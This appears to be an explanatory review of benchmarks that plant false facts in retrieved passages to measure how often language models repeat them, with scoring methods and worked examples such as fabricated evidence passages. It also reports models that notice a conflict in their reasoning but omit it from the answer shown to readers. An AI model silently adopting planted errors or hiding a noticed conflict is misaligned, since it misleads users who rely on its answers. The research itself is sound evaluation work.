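# Benchmarks that measure how often language models adopt misleading retrieved evidence

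## Retrieved passages, stored knowledge and what happens when they disagree

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages of text and a language model answers a question with those passages in its prompt. This lets the model answer questions about events after its training and gives readers a source to check the answer against, but an error in the source can become an error in the answer. Some benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with fixed scoring rules, measure how often that happens. Researchers write a false answer into a passage, give a model the passage and the question, and count how often the model repeats the falsehood. They usually pick questions that the model answers correctly without a passage, so that ignorance can't explain the mistake.

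Errors of this kind reached a large public in May 2024, just after Google announced that it would bring AI Overviews, written answers at the top of its search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon found an overview that suggested keeping cheese on pizza by adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. Morris (2024), in *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, traced the advice to an almost identically worded Reddit post from eleven years earlier that seemed to be a joke. Another overview recommended eating rocks. According to *AI Overviews*, Google's blog post about the episode, practically nobody had ever searched for how many rocks to eat, and very few pages seriously considered the question. The overview linked to a satirical article on the subject, which was on the website of a geological software company.

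Both answers were faithful in the technical sense that they agreed with their source pages; the errors came from the pages. That same week, when asked which US presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the system listed Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, as a 2005 graduate. Morris reported that the university's page correctly gave the graduation years of alumni who shared a president's name, and that the system misread it. Planted-error benchmarks measure how often a model repeats errors in its sources, as in the glue and rocks answers, rather than how often it misreads a correct source.

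Google listed several fixes, including better detection of nonsensical queries, limits on satire, and less use of forum posts where they could mislead. These change which questions get an overview and which pages it draws on. They don't address what a model should do when a bad page is retrieved anyway, which is the part of the problem the benchmarks isolate.

### From question to answer

The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word pieces. One neural network turned each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the stored vectors formed the index. A second network turned each question into a vector of the same length. The system looked for the pieces whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector, calculated by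 multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It passed the best few pieces, typically five or ten, to the generator, a language model called BART with 400 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). BART's input was the question and a retrieved piece joined into one text.

With several pieces, the system had to combine several possible answers. In the simpler of two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x was approximately

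p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the retrieved pieces z. The second factor is the generator's probability for the answer with that piece in its input. The first is the weight of the piece, which grows with the inner product. So a piece counts for more the better it matches the question. The retriever had learned from questions paired with texts that contained their answers, which makes its score a guess that a text holds an answer to this question. No term in the sum stands for whether the text is true.

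Later systems mostly drop the sum and put all the passages into one prompt. The pipeline in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is fairly typical. For each question, it fetched ten web pages through Google's search interface, cut the text into chunks of at most 300 tokens (words or parts of words), and used a ranking model to pick the 30 chunks that best matched the question. A prompt template combines such documents with the question and an instruction. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) based their standard instruction on the templates of two popular open-source libraries. The instruction was "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question," with no guidance on what to do if the context is wrong.

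A bad answer can therefore start in the search, the writing, or both, as MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong* explained. Search systems rank by relevance, and the glue joke probably looked relevant to a question about cheese and pizza. Google would not confirm to the magazine that AI Overviews uses RAG, but it described a language model tied to its ranking system and built to show only what top web results support, which is similar enough to RAG for this purpose. Most planted-error benchmarks remove the search step by supplying an on-topic passage, and study only what the model does with it.

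### Two sources for one fact

A language model learns many facts from its training text before it sees any retrieved passage. The facts it can recall from training alone are called parametric knowledge because they are stored in the model's parameters. Lewis and colleagues found that their RAG system used this knowledge. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer to a question from a standard test set, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. BART alone, given the opening words "The Sun" and no retrieved text, completed Hemingway's title *The Sun Also Rises*.

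The retrieved text could also dominate the model's stored knowledge. The same researchers listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from either year. When the index and the office-holder were from the same year, the system was right about 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. When the years didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. The researchers presented this as an advantage, because replacing the index updates the system without retraining. But the same mechanism also lets a false page override correct stored knowledge.

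Researchers use a closed-book probe, which asks the question with no passage attached, to find out what a model would have answered by itself. The response is the model's prior answer. Wu and colleagues write the prior answer to a question q as r(q), and the answer with a passage c (the "context") in the prompt as r(q|c). A knowledge conflict arises when the passage and the prior answer disagree. The term goes back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which called the division of labour between the passage and the model's stored knowledge "ambiguous and opaque". A reader who sees only the final answer usually can't tell which source it came from.

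This is also why the Google episode doesn't settle much. A controlled test records a model's answers with and without the retrieved passages, but Google's post does not include what its model would have answered without the web pages. Nobody can therefore tell whether the pages overrode correct stored knowledge or the model had no better answer. Pham and Tran (2026) write in *Don't Pick a Winner* that the model behind the glue and rock answers did have the correct knowledge, which is plausible, since few models would recommend glue unprompted.

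### One question with and without a passage

One example published with ClashEval concerns an Olympic record, which the answer key lists as 49.45 seconds. In separate runs, OpenAI's model GPT-4o gave this time both without a passage and with the true passage. Wu and colleagues then replaced the time in the passage and asked again. GPT-4o adopted the false time when the passage contained 1:13.567, about one and a half times the true value, but kept to 49.45 when the passage contained 4.904 seconds.

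The printed question in this example is about the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating, which takes the best skaters more than twelve minutes, but the time 49.45 is from the men's 100 metres butterfly at the Tokyo Games. Since GPT-4o answered 49.45 unaided, it probably received the swimming question, and only the printed label is wrong. The altered times are also multiples of 49.045 instead of 49.45, apparently because a program misread the decimals. The example still illustrates the point despite these errors, but they are a reminder that a benchmark counts an answer as right when it matches the answer key.

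A second example is a question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The correct answer in the benchmark is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage. It answered 30 mg when given the true passage and 45 mg when the dose in the passage was changed to 45 mg.

### The four cases

Either source can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The two examples cover all of them.

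| Prior answer | Passage | Example | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Olympic record, true passage | Little: both sources lead to the correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | Olympic record, passage altered to 1:13.567 | The failure that the benchmarks count: the model drops a correct answer and repeats the planted error |
| Wrong | Right | Olanzapine, prior answer 20 mg, passage with 30 mg | Whether the model uses passages at all: one that ignores them stays wrong |
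| Wrong | Wrong | Olanzapine, prior answer 20 mg, passage altered to 45 mg | Whether the model can avoid a false answer when neither source supplies the true one, for instance by abstaining |

The third row is there because a model can pass the second by ignoring every passage. As Wu and colleagues point out, a benchmark made only of wrong passages would give such a model a perfect score. Suppose a model's prior answers are right on 50 of 100 questions, and researchers ask each question twice, once with a true passage and once with an altered one. If the model always ignores the passage, it adopts no planted errors and gets 100 of the 200 trials right. A model that always copies the passage also gets 100 trials right, but adopts all 100 planted errors. The first model looks flawless by adoption count alone, yet it is no more accurate than the second and gains nothing from a search system.

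The same arithmetic shows why an adoption rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. The copying model adopts 100 planted errors, but its original answer was correct in only 50 of those trials. In the other 50, it replaced one false answer with another. That is still bad for the user, but it is a different fault, and Wu and colleagues exclude such trials when they compute accuracy. A model can also resist a false passage and still be wrong. When the olanzapine passage contained 12 mg, GPT-4o kept its answer of 20 mg, which was also incorrect.

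A model can still answer correctly when both its prior answer and the retrieved passage are wrong, as in the fourth row. Another ClashEval example concerns the birthplace of Ivan Rybovalov, which is Simferopol. GPT-4o's prior answer was Kharkiv, but when the passage gave the birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", the model answered Simferopol. The altered name or the rest of the passage may have helped. A prior answer is one response to one prompt, and a model's parameters can hold more information than that response shows.

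Pham and Tran treat the two columns as separate yes-or-no variables and compare both sources with the real-world answer. This choice matters because a test that scored answers against the passage would measure faithfulness instead, and the glue recipe would pass.

### From swapped names to research agents

Longpre and colleagues set up the basic experiment in 2021, but they wanted models to follow the altered passage. They took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another entity, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. A model that still answered "Germany" failed, because the researchers worried that models would recite memorised answers and ignore newer information. Two years later, Chen and colleagues built RGB, a benchmark that treats the altered passage as an error to catch. They called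 the ability to handle such errors counterfactual robustness. ClashEval (2024) pairs wrong passages with right ones and varies the size of the planted error. By 2026, researchers had extended the experiment to research agents, which run many searches on their own before answering. *DRNOISE* (2026) adds one false document to a searchable collection, leaves the truthful records in place, and lets the agent decide what to look up and when to stop. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues plant documents that support a false conclusion and count the final reports that endorse it, excluding those that only mention or refute it.

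## Checking what the model knows and writing the wrong passage

To build a test item, researchers first ask the model the question without any passage, then write a passage that contradicts its answer. A flaw in either step can spoil the measurement. If the model's correct answer was only a guess, a switch to the planted error shows little, because the passage had no firm knowledge to override. If the passage is clumsy, the model may keep its answer for reasons other than spotting the error.

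### One answer or thirty

The simplest closed-book probe asks each question once. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked models about dated news events and told them to reply with a fixed phrase if they didn't know the answer. It counted a question as "known" for a model if the model answered correctly, and "unknown" if it answered wrongly or abstained. Of 1,825 questions about older events, GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749. An adoption rate over known questions therefore covers different questions for each model, and DeepSeek-V3's smaller set probably leans towards the most famous events.

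Lai and Huang set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero, so the model picks the most probable token at every step. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) also uses this "greedy" decoding in its probe to avoid sampling noise. But a repeatable answer can still be a guess. If a model spreads its probability over a dozen plausible cities and the right one is slightly ahead with 15%, greedy decoding returns the right city every time, and the question is counted as known.

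Sampling exposes such cases because, at a temperature above zero, the model draws its words partly at random, so a weakly held answer appears in some samples but not others. Gekhman and colleagues introduced a method called SliCK in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). It uses ten different prompts per question, each with four randomly chosen worked examples, and collects one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers from each prompt. A fact is "highly known" if the greedy answer is right under all ten prompts, and "maybe known" if it is right under only some of them.

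*When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to ClashEval's questions. They drew 32 answers per question and called a fact highly known if at least 85% were right, maybe known if at least 30% but less than 85% were, weakly known if some but less than 30% were, and unknown if none were. These cut-offs are conventions, and other papers use different ones. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) counts knowledge as mastered if mean accuracy is at least about 0.80, with some tolerance, and *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?* (2025) requires a right answer under every prompt.

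Whether a question counts as known depends a good deal on the rule used. The table shows how likely a question is to pass under three rules, if each sample is independent and has a fixed chance of being right. The middle rule is Zhou and colleagues' 85% threshold, which requires at least 28 of 32 samples to be right.

| Chance that one sample is right | One sampled answer | At least 28 of 32 | 30 of 30 |
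|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 4% |
| 99% | 99% | Almost 100% | 74% |

If the check samples only one answer per question, many lucky guesses pass as knowledge. Requiring thirty correct answers out of thirty excludes those guesses, but it also excludes nearly every fact that the model gets right nine times in ten. Only the facts the model knows most firmly remain, so the measured adoption rate is probably misleadingly low.

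A model that answers a question correctly every time can still change its answer when given misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*Illusions of Confidence?*, 2026) collected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. With misleading context in the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading answers from other agents that agreed on that name.

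Xu and colleagues therefore probed related facts as well. Their score is

S = p · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of right answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for m neighbouring questions. A model that has merely memorised one isolated fact gets a low score. In a milder test, limited to questions with a perfect p, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8% on the 35% with the lowest. That is a real difference, though the high scorers were hardly immune.

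### Lucky guesses and changed prompts

Lucky guesses tend to raise the measured adoption rate, because models follow wrong passages more readily on facts they barely know. Zhou and colleagues found that on unknown and weakly known questions, answers agreed with the altered passage more than 70% of the time, even when the alteration was extreme. On highly known questions, agreement dropped quickly as the alterations became more extreme. Suppose a benchmark lists 100 questions as known, but the model answered 20 of them correctly by luck. If the model adopts the error on 40% of the 80 facts it knows and on 90% of the 20 it guessed, the published rate is 50%, ten points too high.

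Changing the prompt can cause a question the model knows to be classed as unknown, or the reverse. An instruction that invites abstention, like Lai and Huang's, may lead a cautious model to withhold facts it would have given if required to answer. The worked examples in a prompt can also change an uncertain answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Because the probe and the main test must use different prompts, an answer can change between them even if the passage had no influence.

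In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked what the model knew more carefully than most. They tried ten instructions asking for an answer and a paragraph of supporting background, then kept the most stable, with slightly different wording for ChatGPT and GPT-4. A separate model checked that the paragraph supported the answer. The researchers then gave the paragraph back to the original model as evidence and asked the question again, reasoning that a model with a firm answer should repeat it.

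ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer when asked the same question again. It first said that an NBA game couldn't fit within the span of the Six-Day War, on the grounds that the war lasted only six days and a game takes around two hours. The second time, it said that one could. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works drawn from the Wikidata database, ChatGPT changed 4.7% of its answers the second time, and the open model Vicuna-33B changed 16.6%.

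Xie and colleagues dropped those questions, along with abstentions and badly supported answers, which made the test much smaller. Of PopQA's 14,267 questions, about 7,950 passed all the checks for ChatGPT and only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. The remaining questions are cleaner, but they are skewed towards those on which the model can write a coherent paragraph.

### Swapping the answer in a real passage

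After identifying the questions a model can answer, researchers need a passage that gives a wrong answer. Longpre and colleagues made theirs by entity substitution, the kind of swap that replaced Germany with Taiwan. In the standard version, software replaced the original answer with one drawn at random from the dataset's other answers of the same type, such as another person or date. One question was about whom you meet at the gates of heaven. The substitution replaced Saint Peter, who guards the gates in the original passage, with Mary Quant, a twentieth-century fashion designer.

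The researchers checked 80 to 100 passages by hand for each type of substitution. They found the new name grammatical in 84% of these same-type swaps, compared with 98% for the unaltered text. Grammaticality is a weak test, though, since even the Mary Quant substitution passes it.

Their main model was T5, an early Google language model, which they trained further on one of two question sets: Natural Questions, which pairs questions from real users with Wikipedia passages, or NewsQA, which uses news stories. They didn't run a closed-book probe. Instead they kept the questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage, so a right answer could have come from reading as well as from memory. On the altered passage they then counted original answers, substitutes and anything else. If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes, the memorisation ratio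 is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

Longpre and colleagues considered a high ratio (M) undesirable, but in a planted-error benchmark it would look like resistance to the errors. M is a poor proxy for an adoption rate because it excludes answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. Suppose 100 altered passages produce 20 original answers, 50 substitutes and 30 others. M is 20/70, or about 29%, while the adoption rate over all 100 is 50%. If a model mostly failed at the task and gave two originals, two substitutes and 96 unrelated answers, M would be 50% and the adoption rate 2%.

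The T5 model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. The model trained on NewsQA gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. On Natural Questions, M was 29.5% for questions from the training data but only 1.5% for test questions whose answers did not occur there. M also increased with model size. On training questions and test questions with familiar answers, it rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion.

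In a hand-checked sample of 40 "other" answers, the model had made up almost half. For example, when an altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". A fifth of the sample were original or substitute answers that strict matching had missed, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros".

Longpre and colleagues also tested edits that created no conflict, replacing the answer with another name for the same thing, such as changing "Saint Peter" to "Simon Peter". The model still gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. Part of the effect of a planted error may therefore come from the editing itself, and a benchmark without harmless edits for comparison can't measure how much.

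Their type-swap test instead replaced the answer with one of the wrong kind, so a passage might say that the United Nations or the number 42 guards the gates of heaven. Human raters found only 16% of these passages fluent, as intended. When text replaced a number or date, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time. When the original answer was a name, the model was more likely to copy the substitute. These results are memorisation ratios, which exclude responses that match neither the original answer nor the substitute.

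The researchers suggested that such models might be partly robust, if only by accident, to attacks with obviously false answers. But the 83% applies only to questions from the training data or with familiar answers. The ratio was low for unfamiliar answers, even though the substitutes were just as absurd. If the model had simply been recognising nonsense, it should have done so there as well, so memorised answers probably explain at least part of the result.

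### Writing the false passage from scratch

Two years later, Xie and colleagues suspected that bad editing explained much of the models' tendency to keep their original answers. They first repeated entity substitution on eight newer models. The models often kept their original answers despite the edited passages, especially the three closed ones, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. In the paper's example, an edited sentence reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answers that the capital is Washington, D.C.

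For each question, the researchers then replaced the model's prior answer with another of the same kind and had ChatGPT write a whole passage of realistic, made-up evidence for the new claim. They kept a passage only if a checking model found that it supported the claim. The checking model was right on 99% of 200 hand-labelled examples. One passage they kept gives Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cites the French government's website and mentions a royal palace, museums and galleries.

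Passages like this changed the models' answers far more often. The published table includes a test with two generated passages supporting the new answer and none supporting the prior answer. On PopQA, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. The models chose between the prior answer, the new answer and "uncertain". ChatGPT picked "uncertain" only 0.2% of the time, so it chose the new answer in about 96% of cases.

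Xie and colleagues kept questions that the model had got wrong, and for those questions the opposing passage gave the truth, so that 96% is not the adoption rate for planted errors. For instance, one model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Before the checks, ChatGPT had answered 44.6% of PopQA's questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly. Calculating an adoption rate for planted errors from the resulting dataset, ConflictQA, requires separating the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.

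The ratio also varied with the type of question. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning, it ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B in the same two-passage test.

Some of the remaining resistance came from faulty items. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model kept its prior answer, and attributed 34 to ambiguous passages, conflicts with common sense or questions that gave the answer away. One passage describes snow as black, then explains that its crystals reflect all colours equally, "resulting in a white appearance". Another item pairs a question about the sport played at EuroBasket 1953 with a false passage that gives the answer as cycling, although the tournament's name points to basketball.

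### How a clumsy passage can look like a robust model

The London sentence still contains the words "USA" and "Washington Monument", which are both clues to the original answer. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found that names act as indices to a model's memory. If so, leftover names could lead a model to the right answer even if it doesn't detect that the passage is wrong. Xie and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 70B and Vicuna-33B resisted substituted text more than their smaller versions did, and guessed that large models are more sensitive to incoherence. The larger models may instead have learned more about the Washington Monument, and this evidence makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

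A single adoption rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how the misleading passages were written as well as on the model. Suppose one model adopts 50% of planted errors on a benchmark that swaps names, while a different model adopts 95% on a benchmark that generates its passages. The first model may be better at rejecting errors, or the first benchmark may have left more clues in its passages. A low rate on edited passages is also weak evidence that the model would resist convincingly written false ones.

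The two methods differ in more than smoothness. ChatGPT wrote the generated passages to support the false answer, so they contain reasons and repetition that swapping a name doesn't add. Néma's imaginary page on a government website is extra evidence, and a model might reasonably give it some weight. To isolate coherence, researchers would have to compare clumsy and fluent passages that make the same claim equally often and with equal support. Xie and colleagues' experiment shows that how the passage is written matters a great deal, but it can't separate the effect of coherence from that of persuasion.

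Both methods are still in use. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) creates its passages by entity substitution and lists as a limitation that this can put a non-American city in the phrase "born in [City], Illinois". It also leaves to future work the updating of pronouns and abbreviations that refer to the replaced entity. ClashEval's numerical edits keep the grammar intact, but the rest of the passage can still contain clues to the true value.

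Mixed passages still cause errors in newer models. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in documents with fictitious ones and tested how well models reasoned about the documents. Every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, became less accurate as the share rose from zero towards half. Unfamiliar names may explain some of the decline, since replacing all the names also lowered accuracy.

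Lai and Huang used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write 96.8% of their false passages as fluent news-style accounts, matched in length to the true ones. Only 0.9% came from name swaps. An automatic check rejected any false passage that contained the true answer or lacked the planted one. But as Lai and Huang point out, a passage can imply an answer without naming it. For example, a passage about London that mentions the Washington Monument would pass a check that only searches for "Washington, D.C."

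### Conflicts from real documents

A more basic objection is that search engines are unlikely to return invented passages, such as one saying that Mary Quant guards heaven. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues argued in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) that invented conflicts give a misleading picture of how models use retrieved text. They kept the questions that a model answered wrongly without a passage, then gave it a real passage containing the right answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla had contracted malaria in 1873, and the passage gave the correct disease, cholera.

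Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B rarely repeated their wrong prior answers, doing so in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases across six question sets. Kortukov and colleagues concluded that models' tendency to ignore retrieved information "is not a significant practical problem". Longpre and colleagues had earlier reported figures of up to 75%, which suggested that it was.

The comparison is loose because the documents were not the only difference. Besides using real documents, the experiment used newer models, and their prior answers were wrong instead of right. Models are probably less confident in their wrong answers on average, which alone would make those answers easier to correct. The experiment also tests whether a model accepts a correction, and it can't measure the adoption of planted errors because its passages contain none. A high score is good, but a model that copies whatever it reads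 would also get one.

Two of its findings do apply to planted-error tests. One is that a model keeps its wrong answer more often when the passage mentions that answer. For example, a model that had answered "Beyoncé" without the passage kept that answer after reading that Coldplay was the main act of the Super Bowl 50 halftime show and Beyoncé was a guest. When Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer, the passage contained that answer 32% to 88% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% across all conflicts.

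To test whether the mention itself had an effect, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". Llama 2 7B then kept its wrong answer more often on every question set, by 4.4 to 11.6 percentage points. Deleting the wrong answer from passages that contained it had a smaller effect, at most 1.8 points in any of the three models. In a planted-error benchmark, the model's prior answer is right, so one overlooked mention of that answer in the passage could make the model look more resistant than it is.

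Exact matching can also mark a correct prior answer as wrong, because it treats "three" and "3" as different answers. If the model repeats that answer after reading the passage, it appears to have ignored a correction. Kortukov and colleagues used a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and a second filter to remove prior answers that didn't contradict the passage. With these two safeguards, the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that appeared to ignore a correction fell from between 2.1% and 9.2% to between 0.4% and 3.4%.

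Benchmarks built from real documents also yield fewer usable conflicts as models improve. The trivia set TriviaQA yielded 2,555 for Llama 2 7B and 1,185 for the stronger Mixtral, because Mixtral already knew more of the answers. Planted-error benchmarks gain potential test cases as models improve, since each fact a model learns can be contradicted. A test that was realistic on both counts would collect real pages that are wrong about things the model knows, like the satirical article about eating rocks. Finding thousands of such pages and checking each one is much harder than having a language model write them.

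## Scoring whether a model adopts, detects or corrects the error

Chen and colleagues named counterfactual robustness in RGB, their 2023 benchmark. RGB has three scores: how often the model answers correctly, how often it reports an error in the retrieved documents, and how often it then corrects that error.

Chen and colleagues needed questions that a model could answer unaided, so they had ChatGPT write them. Starting from a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, for instance, ChatGPT produced "Who was awarded the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature?" and the answer, Abdulrazak Gurnah. They checked the answers by hand, retrieved documents for each question, and replaced the right answer in those documents with a wrong one. This gave 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese.

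Each RGB prompt contained five documents and a warning that they might include factual errors. If the documents were inconsistent with the facts, the model had to write "There are factual errors in the provided documents" and then give the correct answer. RGB's results therefore measure how models perform when they have been warned about possible errors.

Accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer word for word. The error detection rate is the share that contain the prescribed sentence about factual errors. Because models often ignore prescribed wording, Chen and colleagues also had ChatGPT judge whether each response identified an error. The error correction rate is the share of responses identifying an error that also give the right answer.

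| Model and language | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with altered documents | Detection, fixed sentence | Detection, judged by ChatGPT | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 57.14% |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91% | 17% | 1% | 3% | 33.33% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77% | 12% | 5% | 4% | 25.00% |

ChatGPT lost most of its accuracy despite the warning, and it rarely reported an error. Chen and colleagues tested six models on RGB, but the table is short because they scored this part only for models that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly without documents.

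The correction rates look more precise than they are. With 100 questions per language, a detection rate of 7% means seven responses, and the English correction rate of 57.14% is four out of seven. Likewise, 33.33% is one out of three and 25% is one out of four. Chen and colleagues published only percentages, so these counts are inferred from their table, but they fit exactly. They are also consistent with the benchmark's code page, *An implementation for Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, where one script produces both the ChatGPT-judged detection rate and the correction rate. One different response would have changed the English correction rate to 43% or 71%, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 84%.

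The counts also suggest that when ChatGPT resisted an error, it usually did not warn the reader. It answered nine English questions correctly but corrected a reported error in only four responses, so at least five correct answers came without a recognised warning. In Chinese, at least 16 of the 17 correct answers came without one.

Newer models do better on the same test. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on RGB's English questions. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 71%, and it reported an error in 77% of its responses.

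### What a fall in accuracy leaves out

When ChatGPT's English accuracy fell to 9%, RGB's scores did not show what the other 91 responses contained. Most of them probably repeated the planted answer, since Chen and colleagues concluded that models often trust false retrieved information over their own knowledge. But some may have given an unrelated wrong answer, and others may have declined to answer. The instructions supplied a different fixed sentence for declining.

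*RAGStress* (2026), a more recent benchmark of corrupted documents, has the same limitation. It compares the letter a model picks in a multiple-choice question with the answer key. A wrong letter could mean that the model adopted the error in the corrupted text or that it made an unrelated mistake, and a one-letter answer can't include a warning about the error.

Sorting responses under four labels solves the first of these problems, and noting whether each response mentions the conflict solves the other. Suppose the altered documents in RGB's Nobel question named Louise Glück, who won the prize a year earlier. The possible responses would look like this:

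| Label | Response with no warning | Response that flags the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Abdulrazak Gurnah." | "The documents name Louise Glück, but the winner was Abdulrazak Gurnah." |
| Adopted | "Louise Glück." | "I remember a different winner, but going by the documents it was Louise Glück." |
| Other error | "Annie Ernaux." | "The documents are wrong. It was Annie Ernaux." |
| Abstained | "I can't answer this question." | "The documents contradict what I know, so I can't give an answer." |

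If a model's prior answers are right on n questions, and its responses to the altered passages contain c correct answers, a adoptions, o other errors and b abstentions, then

c + a + o + b = n.

The adoption rate is a/n and accuracy is c/n. ClashEval's context bias is an adoption rate of this kind, while its prior bias measures the opposite fault, rejecting a true passage. Accuracy alone gives only the sum of a, o and b. Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, but one adopts the planted error 55 times and abstains five times, while the other adopts it five times and abstains 55 times. Despite their equal accuracy, the first model would give users a false answer more than half the time, while the second would usually give them no answer.

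*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered the passages given to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for 37 questions about well-known facts. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages or to reply "Not enough information". When all three passages in the prompt were altered, the model lost 72.0% of the answers it had got right from clean passages. Only 15.2% of all its responses in that condition contained a planted value, while 62.9% were abstentions. The denominators differ, so the comparison is rough, but accuracy alone would have suggested that the model mostly adopted the planted values, when it mostly abstained.

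The labels can overlap. In Fasolino's experiment, 57.6% of the responses that contained a planted value also abstained, quoting the false value and then reporting that the passages lacked enough information. Fasolino's percentages imply that 139 of the 905 runs with at least one altered passage produced a response containing a planted value, and that 80 of those 139 responses also abstained. The adoption rate is therefore about 15% if those 80 count as adoptions and 6.5% if they count as abstentions. Either choice is defensible, but benchmark designers have to state which one they made.

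Abstention is also weak evidence that a model noticed the error. When Fasolino supplied three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions without passages.

### Silent and flagged adoption

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether a response tells the reader about the conflict. The researchers drew 150 questions on psychology, economics and health from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They used a language model to remove those with no plausible wrong option, which left 142. They then kept the 86 that each of the five test models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B.

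For each question, another model wrote a passage supporting the chosen wrong option and was not told whether the option was right. The passage was then turned into three documents of increasing formality. The casual version was a short LinkedIn post with invented reaction counts, the medium version resembled an encyclopaedia article with at least five citations, and the formal version was laid out as a professional paper. In one case, a patient with a stab wound needs fluid drained from around the heart, but the false documents recommend draining the space around the lungs.

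In a multiple-choice test, Luo and colleagues combined the medium documents with items from two existing benchmarks, ConflictQA and FaithEval. The models wrote a justification of two to four sentences before choosing a letter. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each justification flagged the conflict. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the justifications flagged it. On every dataset except FaithEval, most responses chose the planted answer. The models chose it most often on the psychology questions, where they also flagged the fewest conflicts.

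Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways of adopting an error. In silent adoption, the more common type, the model follows the false document without mentioning a conflict. In flagged adoption, it points out the conflict but gives the planted answer anyway, as Gemini and Qwen did most visibly. Silent adoption is harder for a reader to catch because the response looks like an ordinary answer. In all five models, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. Making a model flag more conflicts might not make it resist more errors, however, because both may be easier when the model is sure of the fact.

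"Silent" means that the response doesn't mention the conflict, though the model may have detected it before answering. Luo and colleagues describe silent adoption as never registering the conflict, but their own data complicate this. Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning traces, the text they produce before answering, than in their justifications. In some cases they apparently detected the conflict but left it out of the text meant for the reader. Claude, by contrast, flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning. A flagging rate therefore depends on which text the judge reads.

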